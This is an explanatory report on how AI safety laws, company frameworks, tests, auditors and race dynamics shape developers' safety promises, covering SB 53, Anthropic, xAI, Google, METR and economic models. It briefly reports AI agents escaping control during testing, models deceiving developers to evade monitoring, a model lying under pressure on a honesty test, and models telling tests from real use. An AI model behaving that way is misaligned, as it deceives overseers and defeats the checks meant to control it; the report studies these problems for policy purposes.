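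The lawsuit also shows how hard it can be to verify what a developer reports. In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and that it recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control if it kills or injures someone. Other losses of control must be reported only if they qualify in another way, such as when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

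OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

### Two documents at Anthropic

For several years, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a given capability level, the company would put a specified safeguard in place or pause. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which could have made those commitments legally binding. But shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The Midas Project describes the new document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

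The promise model predicts this split. If breaching the legal document carries an expected penalty of 4 and breaching the voluntary one carries none, a developer promises 0.6 in the legal document and 1, a full promise, in the voluntary one. If readers judge the developer by the voluntary document, the developer gains the trust that comes with a full promise but risks penalties on only the 0.6 in the legal one.

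The split may also have an innocent explanation. Safety research changes quickly, and a company may want to state an ambitious goal without risking a lawsuit each time it changes a test. The law still partly covers the voluntary policy, because SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic probably could not legally claim to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy while secretly ignoring it, but it could change the policy without changing the legally binding document.

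Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 dropped the central commitment to pause development if the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds, but committed Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. He said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

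This pressure can be very large. Suppose a pause would cost a company $500 million, and its tests leave a 60% chance that a new model has crossed the threshold. If the company declares that it has, it loses $500 million. If the company declares that it hasn't, it pays a penalty only if it is wrong and someone proves it. If an error has a 10% chance of being proven and the fine is $1 million, the expected penalty is $60,000. This difference can affect decisions even if nobody lies, because employees might sincerely ask for one more test or choose the more convenient interpretation of an unclear result.

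A very strict promise can therefore corrupt the measurements that are supposed to trigger it. A milder promise, such as adding a safeguard that costs $5 million, would leave evaluators freer to report what they find. This is a reason to promise less, but equally a reason to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate commitments that reduced their returns, even at a company that sincerely wanted to be safe. In the promise model, the developer's cost of keeping a full promise might rise from $6 million to $60 million as its systems approach a dangerous threshold. A developer that refuses to break its word then promises nothing, because extra trust is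 worth at most $10 million, while one willing to break its word still makes 0.6 of a full promise at an expected penalty of $4 million.

Withdrawing a promise may therefore be more honest than leaving it in place, but the public still loses the commitment when it is most likely to need it. SB 53 does little to prevent this, since a developer can also weaken its legally binding framework if it publishes a justification.

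### A clear promise: xAI's honesty threshold

xAI, the maker of the Grok models, published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, six months after the deadline the company had set itself. It contained a very clear rule: xAI would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

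A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. When critics objected, the company said the threshold didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. The Midas Project answered that the danger of losing control is arguably greater for a model that carries out tasks on its own. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just under the threshold.

The later score could reflect real improvement, since 49% is well below 71.9%. But a score so close to a threshold is weak evidence that a model meets it. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with a true lying rate of 50% would have more than a one-in-four chance of scoring 49% or lower. The threshold was also lenient, because it allowed xAI to release a model that lied in almost half of the test cases.

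These events came before SB 53 took effect, so the promise was voluntary and breaking it carried no fine under that law. But it was much easier to check than OpenAI's promise about GPT-5.3-Codex. Anyone could compare 71.9 with 50, while the Codex dispute depended on what a clause meant and on an ability that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure.

Legal penalties may therefore encourage developers to write vaguely. Suppose the penalty for breaking a full promise is 10, and outsiders have an 80% chance of proving that a developer broke a clear promise but only a 20% chance with a vague one. The expected penalties are then 8 and 2. The developer would make a clear promise of only 0.2, for a net gain of $0.2 million, but a vague promise of 0.8, for a net gain of $3.2 million. Even if readers gave a vague promise half as much credit, the developer would still gain $0.9 million. A rule that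 lets developers choose their own words should require clear wording, or outsiders will struggle to prove a breach.

### Who decides what counts as a new model? Google's Deep Think

The question in Google's case was when its promise to test applies. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

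When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had run additional evaluations, which confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the release, Google published Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. The Midas Project took this as a sign that Deep Think had run on a new, unannounced model for seven days.

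The evidence for an unannounced model is circumstantial, but whether there was one matters less because Google's framework refers to an increase in performance, whatever causes it. A mode that more than doubles a model's score on a difficult test seems to qualify even if the underlying model is the same. Google could reply that one reasoning test is weak evidence of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. If Google did run the additional evaluations before launch, its only failure may be that it didn't show it had done the safety work.

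SB 53 requires new disclosures when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, but it largely lets the developer define that term. One of the ten topics in the framework is how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. A company can therefore report less often by adopting a narrow definition, without weakening any of its tests.

### Who should write the standard?

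Defenders of flexible rules doubt that legislators could write better standards than developers. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who advised Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on their study of SB 53 and has since joined OpenAI, has said that the law's lack of prescription is arguably a strength. He thinks the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

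Deep Think's score supports this argument. If a law had defined a dangerous model by its score on a reasoning test, the jump from 31% to 85% could have made the definition obsolete within months. A prescriptive law can also commit every company to the same mistake, whereas regulators can compare frameworks if companies write their own.

All four disputes also began with a published document. The Midas Project needed a clause in OpenAI's framework to cite and a number from xAI to compare with 71.9%. Publishing frameworks evidently helps outsiders find possible breaches, even if it doesn't prevent them.

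The Midas Project argues that a system in which developers write their own rules will end up with the weakest rules, and that auditors can't solve this if the standard requires little. The group says an auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the company designed it to be easy to comply with.

The four cases support part of this claim, since they show that companies have interpreted their promises narrowly, moved them out of the binding document or withdrawn them. But the Midas Project looks for violations, so its examples can't show how often companies keep commitments that cost them money. Only two cases are about a company's conduct under a framework after SB 53 took effect, too few to establish that frameworks are converging on the weakest one.

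The group's preferred alternative comes from accounting. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit supervised by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules that auditors check American companies against. The rules therefore come from technical experts rather than from the companies, which have a stake in them, and legislators don't need accounting expertise.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a more competitive version for AI. The government would choose the outcomes, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop methods for achieving them. Competition could produce better tests at lower cost, but it could also produce lenient ones, because a developer that can choose among standard-setters has reason to pick the least demanding one. The government would have to revoke the licence of a body whose methods didn't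 work.

That is difficult when the outcome is the absence of a rare catastrophe. Suppose developers under one body's standard have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under another's have a 2% chance. The first group has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and the second has about an 82% chance. The government would therefore learn very little from ten years without a catastrophe about which standard was better. The task is easier for accounting standards, since they mostly concern transactions that have already happened.

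A regulator could set part of the standard without knowing how to measure deception or autonomy. It could require a specific safeguard for every risk tier, and require every threshold to apply to all of a company's models unless the framework lists an exception in advance. It could make developers give notice before weakening a commitment, instead of up to 30 days afterwards, and name someone to settle ambiguous wording before a release. These requirements would have narrowed the disputes over all four companies. They would make promises easier to enforce, but developers could still choose weak thresholds.

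California would probably need a new law to set minimum requirements for the content of frameworks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53, but the law gives no agency express power to add to the ten topics frameworks must cover. Its yearly review, which begins by January 2027, covers only the definitions that determine which models and companies fall under the law. New York's Department of Financial Services could set a minimum without a new law if its rulemaking power extends to the content of frameworks.

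## How tests and auditors check a claim

A developer can ignore even a strict safety standard if nobody can tell whether the developer complies. In the model of a single developer's choice, q stood for the chance that someone catches a false claim. That chance depends on the test, which may measure the wrong thing or give the wrong answer, and on whoever runs it, who may have reasons not to check carefully.

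### What a test leaves out

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. Strongly rewarding the measured parts draws effort away from the rest. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity, which the tests don't measure.

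Suppose an AI developer's safety team has ten weeks before a release. It can improve the model's result on a standard safety test or search for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Spending m weeks on the test prevents 4√m million dollars of harm, and spending h weeks on the search prevents 6√h million. Each extra week on either task therefore prevents less harm than the one before.

A team that splits its time evenly prevents about $22.4 million of harm, of which $8.9 million comes from its work on the test. If a regulator then rewards only the test result, the team spends all ten weeks on the test. That work now prevents $12.6 million of harm, 41% more than before, but this is also the total, because the team has stopped searching. Someone who saw only the test result would think safety had improved, although the team now prevents 43% less harm.

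Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a flat wage can be better than a bonus when an important part of the job is hard to measure. An employer can also split the job, giving one team a target for the test and another a fixed budget to search for flaws the test doesn't cover. The problem is smaller when the two kinds of work help each other, for example when preparing for the test also reveals some of those flaws.

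A product can also pass a test and then behave differently in use. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected when a car was undergoing a laboratory emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The laboratory's instruments worked properly. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions with portable equipment while driving the cars on ordinary roads.

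AI testers can face a similar problem even if no one at the developer intends to cheat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Testing the product that customers use, under the conditions in which they use it, worked for cars and is part of the answer for AI.

Keeping a test's contents secret also helps, but not always. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and a growing set of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The benchmarks gave more weight to reasoning and coding than customers did and, late in each run, less weight to safety. Developers gradually learned which investments raised their scores. When the simulated evaluator kept its questions and scoring weights private, scores moved closer to customers'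 satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. The researchers set many of the weights by hand and treat the results as hypotheses to check in real markets.

### How accurate a test has to be

Even a test that measures the right thing sometimes gives wrong results. Suppose a safety certificate is worth $50 million to a developer, real safety work costs $20 million, and doing the work raises the chance of passing the certificate test from 20% to 90%. That increase of 70 percentage points is worth $35 million, which is more than the work costs, so the developer does it.

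The work is worth doing only if it raises the chance of passing by at least 40 percentage points, which is its cost divided by the certificate's value. A test therefore weakens the incentive as much by failing careful developers as by passing careless ones. A test that passed no careless developers and only 35% of careful ones would give developers no reason to do the work.

Retakes can undermine an accurate test. If developers could try five times and report only their best result, a careless developer would pass about 67% of the time and a careful one almost always. The difference would be only 33 percentage points, too small to make the safety work worthwhile for developers. A regulator therefore needs to know about every attempt.

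How much customers can learn from a certificate also depends on how many developers are careful. If 40 out of 100 are careful, the test passes 36 of them and 12 careless ones, so a certificate holder has a 75% chance of being careful. If only 10 are careful, the test passes 9 of them and 18 careless ones, and the chance falls to 33%.

Rare disasters are even harder to test for. If a system causes one in every million uses, a tester who runs it 10,000 times has a 99% chance of seeing none. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million runs without a disaster. Testers therefore look for warning signs of catastrophic risk, such as a model's ability to help someone make a weapon, and people then have to judge how likely those signs are to lead to harm.

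### Making developers bet on their own compliance

A developer usually knows more about its model than a regulator can learn from a limited sample of results. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a regulator can use that knowledge so that developers that follow a rule choose to enter the market and those that break it choose to stay out.

In one model, a developer pays a fee to enter and picks one licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much the developer may earn, up to a cap, depending on its test results. The menu works if a developer that breaks the rule cannot expect to earn back its fee from any licence, and a developer that follows the rule can expect to earn more than its fee from at least one.

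The simplest licence pays the full cap to a developer that passes a test and nothing to one that fails. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the figures in one of the paper's experiments, a developer breaks even if it has a 6% chance of passing. The test can pass up to 6% of non-compliant developers without making it profitable for them to apply. But the fee has to grow with the market. If a licence were worth $10 billion and the test passed 1% of non-compliant developers, the fee would have to be at least $100 million.

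Singh and colleagues prove that a suitable menu exists only if the patterns of test results that break the rule form a closed, convex set. The set is closed if every pattern exactly on its boundary breaks the rule, and convex if any random mixture of two patterns that break the rule also breaks it.

Many sensible rules aren't convex. Suppose a medical model must be more than 75% accurate for men and more than 75% accurate for women. Model A is 100% accurate for men but 60% for women, and model B is the reverse, so both break the rule. A service that assigns each patient to A or B at random is 80% accurate for both sexes and complies. Under any licence, the service's expected earnings are the average of what A and B would earn alone. If that average covers the licence fee, the expected earnings of at least one of the failing models cover it too, so no menu of licences can admit the service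 and keep out both models.

A regulator facing such a rule must either treat mixtures like this one as non-compliant, which shuts out some developers that follow the rule, or replace the rule with a convex one, such as a minimum for average accuracy across both sexes. Singh and colleagues suggest a weighted average of this kind. But model A's average is 80%, so it would now comply while giving 40% of women a wrong answer. Checklists have the same difficulty, because a developer that fails any item fails the whole list. Regulators may be unable to enforce the full list even if they can enforce each item perfectly.

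When a rule does qualify, a licence can work like a series of bets, with the developer's fee as the stake. Each test question raises or lowers the licence's value, with the odds set so that a borderline model's licence keeps the same value on average.

For example, suppose a rule requires more than 80% accuracy and the fee is 15. Each right answer raises the licence's value by 12.5%, and each wrong answer halves it. If the model is exactly 80% accurate, the value stays the same on average, since 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. If the model gets 90 of 100 questions right, the value grows from 15 to about 588, which the cap reduces to 250. If it gets 80 right, the value falls to less than 0.2. The developer chooses how much to bet, so it can prove its claim quickly if it knows the model meets the rule, but it can't expect to profit from any bet if it knows the model doesn't.

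Singh and colleagues tested their ideas in three small experiments. One regulator prohibited three patterns of results and checked a developer against each separately. It licensed a developer whose results were an even mixture of the three. A regulator that also prohibited mixtures did not license that developer.

Another experiment used bird photographs. In the training pictures, 95% of waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could learn to recognise the background and ignore the bird. The researchers trained one model normally and a second with a method that reduces its reliance on backgrounds. After the regulator used 300 pictures to set up the test, the second model's licence grew to the cap of 250, while the first model never earned back its fee of 15. Most of the difference came from hard cases, such as waterbirds on land.

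The last experiment simulated a fairness rule that let a model's rate of positive decisions differ by at most 0.6 between two groups. Developers with a gap of up to about 0.45 found it worthwhile to enter. The regulator kept out developers who broke the rule, but a few compliant ones, such as some with a gap of 0.5, might also stay out because the test tended to overstate the gap.

These bets work only for questions that have right answers and come up often, so they are much better for measuring errors in medical notes or unequal treatment of loan applicants than for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. They also assume that the developer submits the same system for testing that it sells. Volkswagen broke a similar assumption when it programmed its diesel cars to run full emissions controls only during tests.

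### Trying a model on a few people first

Some harms appear only once people use a model. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) analyse a two-stage policy in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release its model to everyone or only to a limited number of users. After a limited trial, the regulator uses the results to approve a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the model.

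In an invented example, a model is worth $10 a year to each of 100 million users. The regulator thinks the model has a 70% chance of doing $2 of harm to society per user and a 30% chance of doing $40. The expected harm is $13.40 per user, so releasing the model to everyone would cost society a net $340 million a year on average. A ban would avoid that loss but also give up the likely benefits.

A trial with 1 million users costs society $3.4 million on average. Suppose it has an 80% chance of revealing the true harm. If it reveals that the harm is $2, everyone can use the model the next year, for a gain of $800 million. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, so the expected gain from the trial is $448 million.

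A developer that has to pay for all the harm might still skip the trial if it thinks serious harm is unlikely. If it believes the chance is only 5%, it expects to pay $3.90 per user and earn $10, so it releases the model to everyone at once.

The regulator could instead charge $13.40 per user in advance, based on its own estimate. The developer would then lose $3.40 on each trial user, the same as society. But suppose the developer can also choose a trial with 10 million users, which has an 85% chance of revealing the harm. The larger trial costs another $30.6 million. The regulator values the extra information at $28 million, so it prefers the smaller trial. The developer is more confident that the results will be good, so it values the information at $38 million and prefers the larger trial.

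A higher charge could correct this, but the regulator would need to know how optimistic the developer is, and the developer would have reason to sound worried if that lowered its charge. A limit of 1 million users works whatever the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that, in their model, such a limit followed by approval or withdrawal achieves the best possible outcome, whereas no simple tax per user generally does. This policy still works if the developer is too poor to pay for the harm.

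The proof shows only that the policy is best according to the regulator's beliefs, so it gives little assurance if those beliefs are wrong. The policy also relies on trial results that both sides can see, and some harms, such as a gradual loss of skills among users, may take longer to appear than any trial lasts.

In the model, a trial has no value if the developer can't withdraw its product afterwards. The regulator should then allow the release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, and forbid it otherwise. This probably applies to an AI system that anyone can download, since its developer can't recall the copies.

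Developers sometimes limit a release without an order from a regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026. In their model, a developer that bears some of the harm may run a trial voluntarily but tends to include too many people, because it ignores most of the harm to others.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor can run a good test and still write a false report. If the auditor detects 80% of false claims but reports only a quarter of those, then q, the share of false claims it reports, is 20%.

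Companies often choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to please them. Suppose an auditor expects $3 million of future work from a client and would lose it by reporting a violation. If a false report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor $10 million, then lying costs it $0.5 million on average, compared with $3 million for honesty. The chance of exposure would have to exceed 30% to make lying more expensive. If someone else assigned the auditor's clients, honesty would cost it nothing.

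The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a reform of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required many factories to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The two-year experiment covered 473 factories, and the researchers chose about half at random for the new system.

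Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers returned to some factories soon after an audit to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the back-checks showed that the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

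Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the others, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. This is unusually direct evidence that better checking can reduce harm as well as improve reports. The reduction probably depended on the state regulator's power to punish polluters, including by closing factories.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety. An engineer can return to a chimney and repeat a measurement, while two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. A back-check on an AI auditor could at least establish whether the auditor ran the tests it reported and whether repeating them gives the same results.

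### Why auditors need pay when they find nothing

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) finds that paying auditors for each violation they catch can make them work less hard. The model contains 50 auditors and 50 AI companies racing to build a new product. In the main example, a company that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

Each auditor first decides whether to invest in good testing tools. An auditor with good tools catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and one without them never does. Investing lowers the auditor's profit from 0 to −1. Companies see whether their auditor has good tools before deciding how safe to be, and they behave safely only if it does.

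Paying auditors a bounty for catching unsafe companies fails because good auditors deter unsafe behavior, which leaves nothing to catch. The auditor has paid for its tools but collects no bounties, so it stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. Bova's alternative is to pay every auditor in advance and take the money back if it misses an unsafe company. The table shows what an auditor earns under each scheme when the payment is 1.2.

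| Payment scheme | Good auditor | Poor auditor |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | −1 | 0 |
| The same payment for everyone | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| A bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Payment in advance, withdrawn after a miss | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row is the only one in which auditors do better by investing. The payment has to be greater than 1, the profit that an auditor gives up by buying good tools. If poor auditors also caught some unsafe companies, they would sometimes keep the money, so the payment would have to be larger. At a detection rate of 50%, for instance, Bova's formula gives a minimum of 1.33.

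The scheme is slow to improve an industry that is already unsafe. In the model, a good auditor facing companies that refuse to change keeps its payment only 36% of the time, so it loses money unless the payment is above about 2.8. But payments that large also encourage strict auditing where the risk is low and society would prefer faster development. Detection rates can be too high for the same reason, and about 60% works best in the main example.

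Bova's result also requires the government to monitor accidents and near misses so that it can discover what the auditors missed. If the accident is a catastrophe, the discovery would come too late to be of much use. The benefits are also weaker with ten AI companies in the market than with fifty, which matters because few companies build the most advanced models.

Customers can put similar pressure on regulators and auditors. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) models users, developers and regulators, who may be private auditors. Each regulator receives a payoff of 4 when a user adopts an AI system, less 0.5 if it regulates effectively. If users adopt the system no matter how well the regulator works, the regulator gains more by doing nothing, so it does nothing. Harsher punishments for developers then make no difference because nobody imposes them.

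If users can see each regulator's record and trust only the effective ones, a regulator that does nothing loses its users and earns nothing, so it prefers to do its job and earn 3.5. Developers then behave safely too, because a safe developer earns 3.5 after spending 0.5 on safety, while an unsafe one earns 2.5 after losing 1.5 as punishment.

The arrangement fails when regulation is expensive. If regulation costs 5, an effective regulator loses 1 even when every user trusts it. Alalawi and colleagues find that discerning users can then make matters worse in one respect, by avoiding even systems that would have benefited them. They argue that governments should help pay for evaluation and publish information about which evaluators are reliable.

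Alalawi and colleagues find cycles much like those in Bova's model when regulators are rewarded for catching unsafe developers but users trust everyone. Regulators enforce the rules while developers are unsafe and stop once developers improve, and then unsafe development returns.

Pressure from users works only against dangers that they care about, so it does little to protect strangers.

### The outside auditors of 2026

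Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes a voluntary agreement with four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by each company's board. The agreement allows for later federal legislation.

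The companies have since agreed that by 31 December each will form a team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

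This resembles the old system in Gujarat more than the new one. Each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to keep the contract has reason to be lenient. The company also writes the standards, as developers do with their safety frameworks, and these may not exist until a month after it hires the auditor. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that boards would independently review the auditors' reports (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026). A board can force changes that an auditor can't, but it answers to shareholders, who don't bear most of the harm to other people. None of the commitments with set dates requires a company to publish its auditor's report.

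The government could adopt parts of Gujarat's approach to factory audits without writing a full safety standard. An independent body could collect the fees, assign the auditors and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. Random assignment would be harder than it was for factories, because few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. Dave and colleagues note that some of these organisations may also sell other services to developers, which is a conflict of interest. They cite proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluators, which cover access to models, pay that depends on the results, and when an evaluator should step aside.

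METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out a more demanding kind of review at Anthropic between August and October. It studied how much faster the company was improving its models, partly because AI now does some of the research. Faster progress can leave less time for safety work. Its team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

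METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at around twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but the estimate was uncertain even with this much access. On Anthropic's own index of model ability, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4 times.

The review also showed why it matters that outsiders can see the private version of a document. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. In the unpublished version, which METR read, Anthropic called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The public statement may have been literally true, but it left readers more confident that the speed-up was below 2 than Anthropic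 was.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a point of substance, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to please the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

However, readers can't check the reasoning themselves, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious concern, since helping rivals move faster could increase the danger, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason.

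The agreement gave METR some protection against misuse of Anthropic's right to redact the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR could also freely share its main conclusions about risk. Without those terms, readers couldn't have distinguished a complete report from one with its worst findings removed.

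The table compares the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who receives the findings | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The state regulator | Hardly anyone |
| Gujarat, new system | Chance | A central fund | The state regulator | Engineers who repeat the measurements |
| White House Accord | The company | The company that hires the auditor | The company's board | Nobody named in the dated commitments |
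| METR at Anthropic | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | METR, apart from free use of models | The public, with redactions | Readers, but without most of the key evidence |

METR doesn't depend on Anthropic's money, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs the company to grant access. A company that dislikes a review can decline the next one, and the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to invite a reviewer. A law could give evaluators a right of access. It could also let a second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality, examine the redacted evidence and report publicly whether it supports the conclusions. This would be the closest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks, and it wouldn't reveal the redacted material to rivals.

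## How rivalry between developers changes the response, and why some ask for rules

A developer that spends two months testing a model gives its rivals that time to catch up. Suppose the developer whose safety work costs $20 million also has a 20% chance of losing $300 million in contracts to a faster competitor if it waits. Its cost of real compliance, k, is then $80 million. At a 10% detection rate, the penalty needed to deter a false claim rises from $200 million to $800 million, although the safety work still costs $20 million.

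The extra $60 million disappears if the rival has to wait too. So a developer can honestly say that a safeguard is too expensive to adopt alone and still want a law that requires everyone to adopt it. A developer may also want the law simply because it would hurt competitors more.

### Spending on speed or on safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows it down. Splitting the same total resources among more firms makes the race faster and a catastrophe more likely. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even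 though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

A small model, which is not taken from their paper, gives the same pattern. Suppose n firms compete for a prize of $10 billion, and each spends a share a of its resources on speed. The winner's AGI causes a catastrophe with probability a, and a catastrophe costs every firm $10 billion and destroys the prize. A firm that put everything into speed would reach AGI at a rate of R per year, so R = 1 means an average wait of one year. Firms discount the future by 10% a year. Firm i's expected payoff, in billions of dollars, is:

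10 × [Raᵢ(1 − aᵢ) − R(a₁² + … + aₙ²)] / [0.1 + R(a₁ + … + aₙ)]

The top line sets the chance that firm i wins safely against the chance that any firm wins unsafely, and the bottom line allows for the wait. When all firms choose the same share, none of them gains by changing it if:

0.1(1 − 4a) + Ra[(n − 1) − (3n − 1)a] = 0

| Number of firms | Chance of catastrophe, R = 0.1 | Chance of catastrophe, R = 1 | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm, R = 1 |
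|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% | $1.8 billion |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 26.7% | 28.2% | −$1.4 billion |

The critical number here is three. With five firms, each expects to lose $1.3 billion by racing, after allowing for the wait, and would be better off if AGI never arrived. Yet none stops, because a firm that gave up on speed while the others carried on would lose $2.6 billion. It would still face the catastrophe but could no longer win the prize. Dziuda explains in an account published by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate".

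The table also shows why limiting resources, such as computing power, can increase or reduce safety. With two firms, both expect to gain from AGI, so they rush when scarce resources make the wait long. More resources shorten the wait, which lets the firms put more into safety. With five firms, each expects to lose from AGI, and a long wait is one of the few reasons to hold back. More resources bring AGI sooner whatever any one firm does, so each concentrates on winning. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same reversal at their critical number. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, although fewer competitors may also mean higher prices and less innovation.

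If a law limited all five firms (with R = 1) to spending 10% of their resources on speed, each firm's expected loss of $1.3 billion would become an expected gain of about $0.7 billion. A firm that adopted the limit alone would see its expected loss grow to $1.8 billion. All five firms would therefore support the law, even though none would adopt the limit voluntarily.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a larger difference between racing and a common rule. In its model, three laboratories divide their computing power between customers, research and safety while AI progresses from automating the engineering of AI models to surpassing human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Under a common limit on research chosen to maximise their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the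 chance falls to 4.1%.

If every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, without limiting research, the risk would fall only to 53.6%. Gan objects to the White House Accord for this reason, since it sets no limit on speed. Restraint by one laboratory also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a published scenario, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The model is therefore more useful for comparing policies than for estimating how dangerous the race is.

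### When rivals slow down without a law

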